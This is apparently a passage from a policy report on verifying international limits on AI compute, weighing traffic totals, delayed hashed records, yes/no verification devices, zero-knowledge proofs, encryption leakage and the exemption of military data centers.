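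With only totals, the verifier would not know which pods exchanged data with each other, the information most relevant to cluster size. In the earlier example, 128 pods exchanging data as one cluster could have the same totals as 64 separate pairs. Totals are therefore more useful for checking a cap than for finding a cluster.

Delaying the reports would protect information that loses its value quickly. For instance, if regular exchanges stopped, a competitor could infer that a training run had ended and a new model might be coming. The operator could give the verifier hashes of its records immediately and release the records months later. The verifier could then use the hashes to detect any changes made in the meantime, but it might discover a violation too late to stop it.

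A yes-or-no verdict reveals even less. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar approach. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes CIVET and TRIS, two systems for checking warheads without revealing their design. Each analyzes radiation measurements inside an isolated device and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. A similar system for AI could report only whether any group of accelerators exceeded the limit.

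Repeated verdicts can still leak information. If the verifier could choose a new threshold for each question, 10 answers would let it estimate a pod's traffic to within about a thousandth of the possible range. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance. The verifier would also have little to investigate after a "no", and would have to trust that the device's "yes" was correct.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually provide such verdicts without a protected facility. They show cryptographically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs. But they are slow. In one test, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100. At that speed, 300 random checks would take one A100 about 2.8 days. The proofs also don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI accelerators.

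Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that encrypted traffic between users and AI models differed by model and type of request. Operators can reduce this leakage by sending data at a constant rate. Encrypting traffic between accelerators can slow them down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a low single-digit percentage slowdown for a well-configured 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. The slowdown is larger when the chips have to combine results at every layer.

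A shaper works equally well with encrypted traffic, but Baker and colleagues note that a tap that checks content needs either unencrypted data or the key. Under the gateway design, the operator could store the keys and supply them to the protected facility later. The operator and the verifier would have to generate the keys jointly so that the operator couldn't hide messages in them.

Military users need to protect more than model designs. A sudden rise in traffic could reveal that an operation was about to begin, even if the verifier saw only hourly totals. Longer delays or constant-rate traffic would help hide this, but inspectors could still see sensitive equipment or activities nearby. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, and estimates that this would take one to two years.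 Governments might still refuse to open the data centers that run military AI. If the agreement exempted those sites, the verifier would have no evidence about the clusters inside them.
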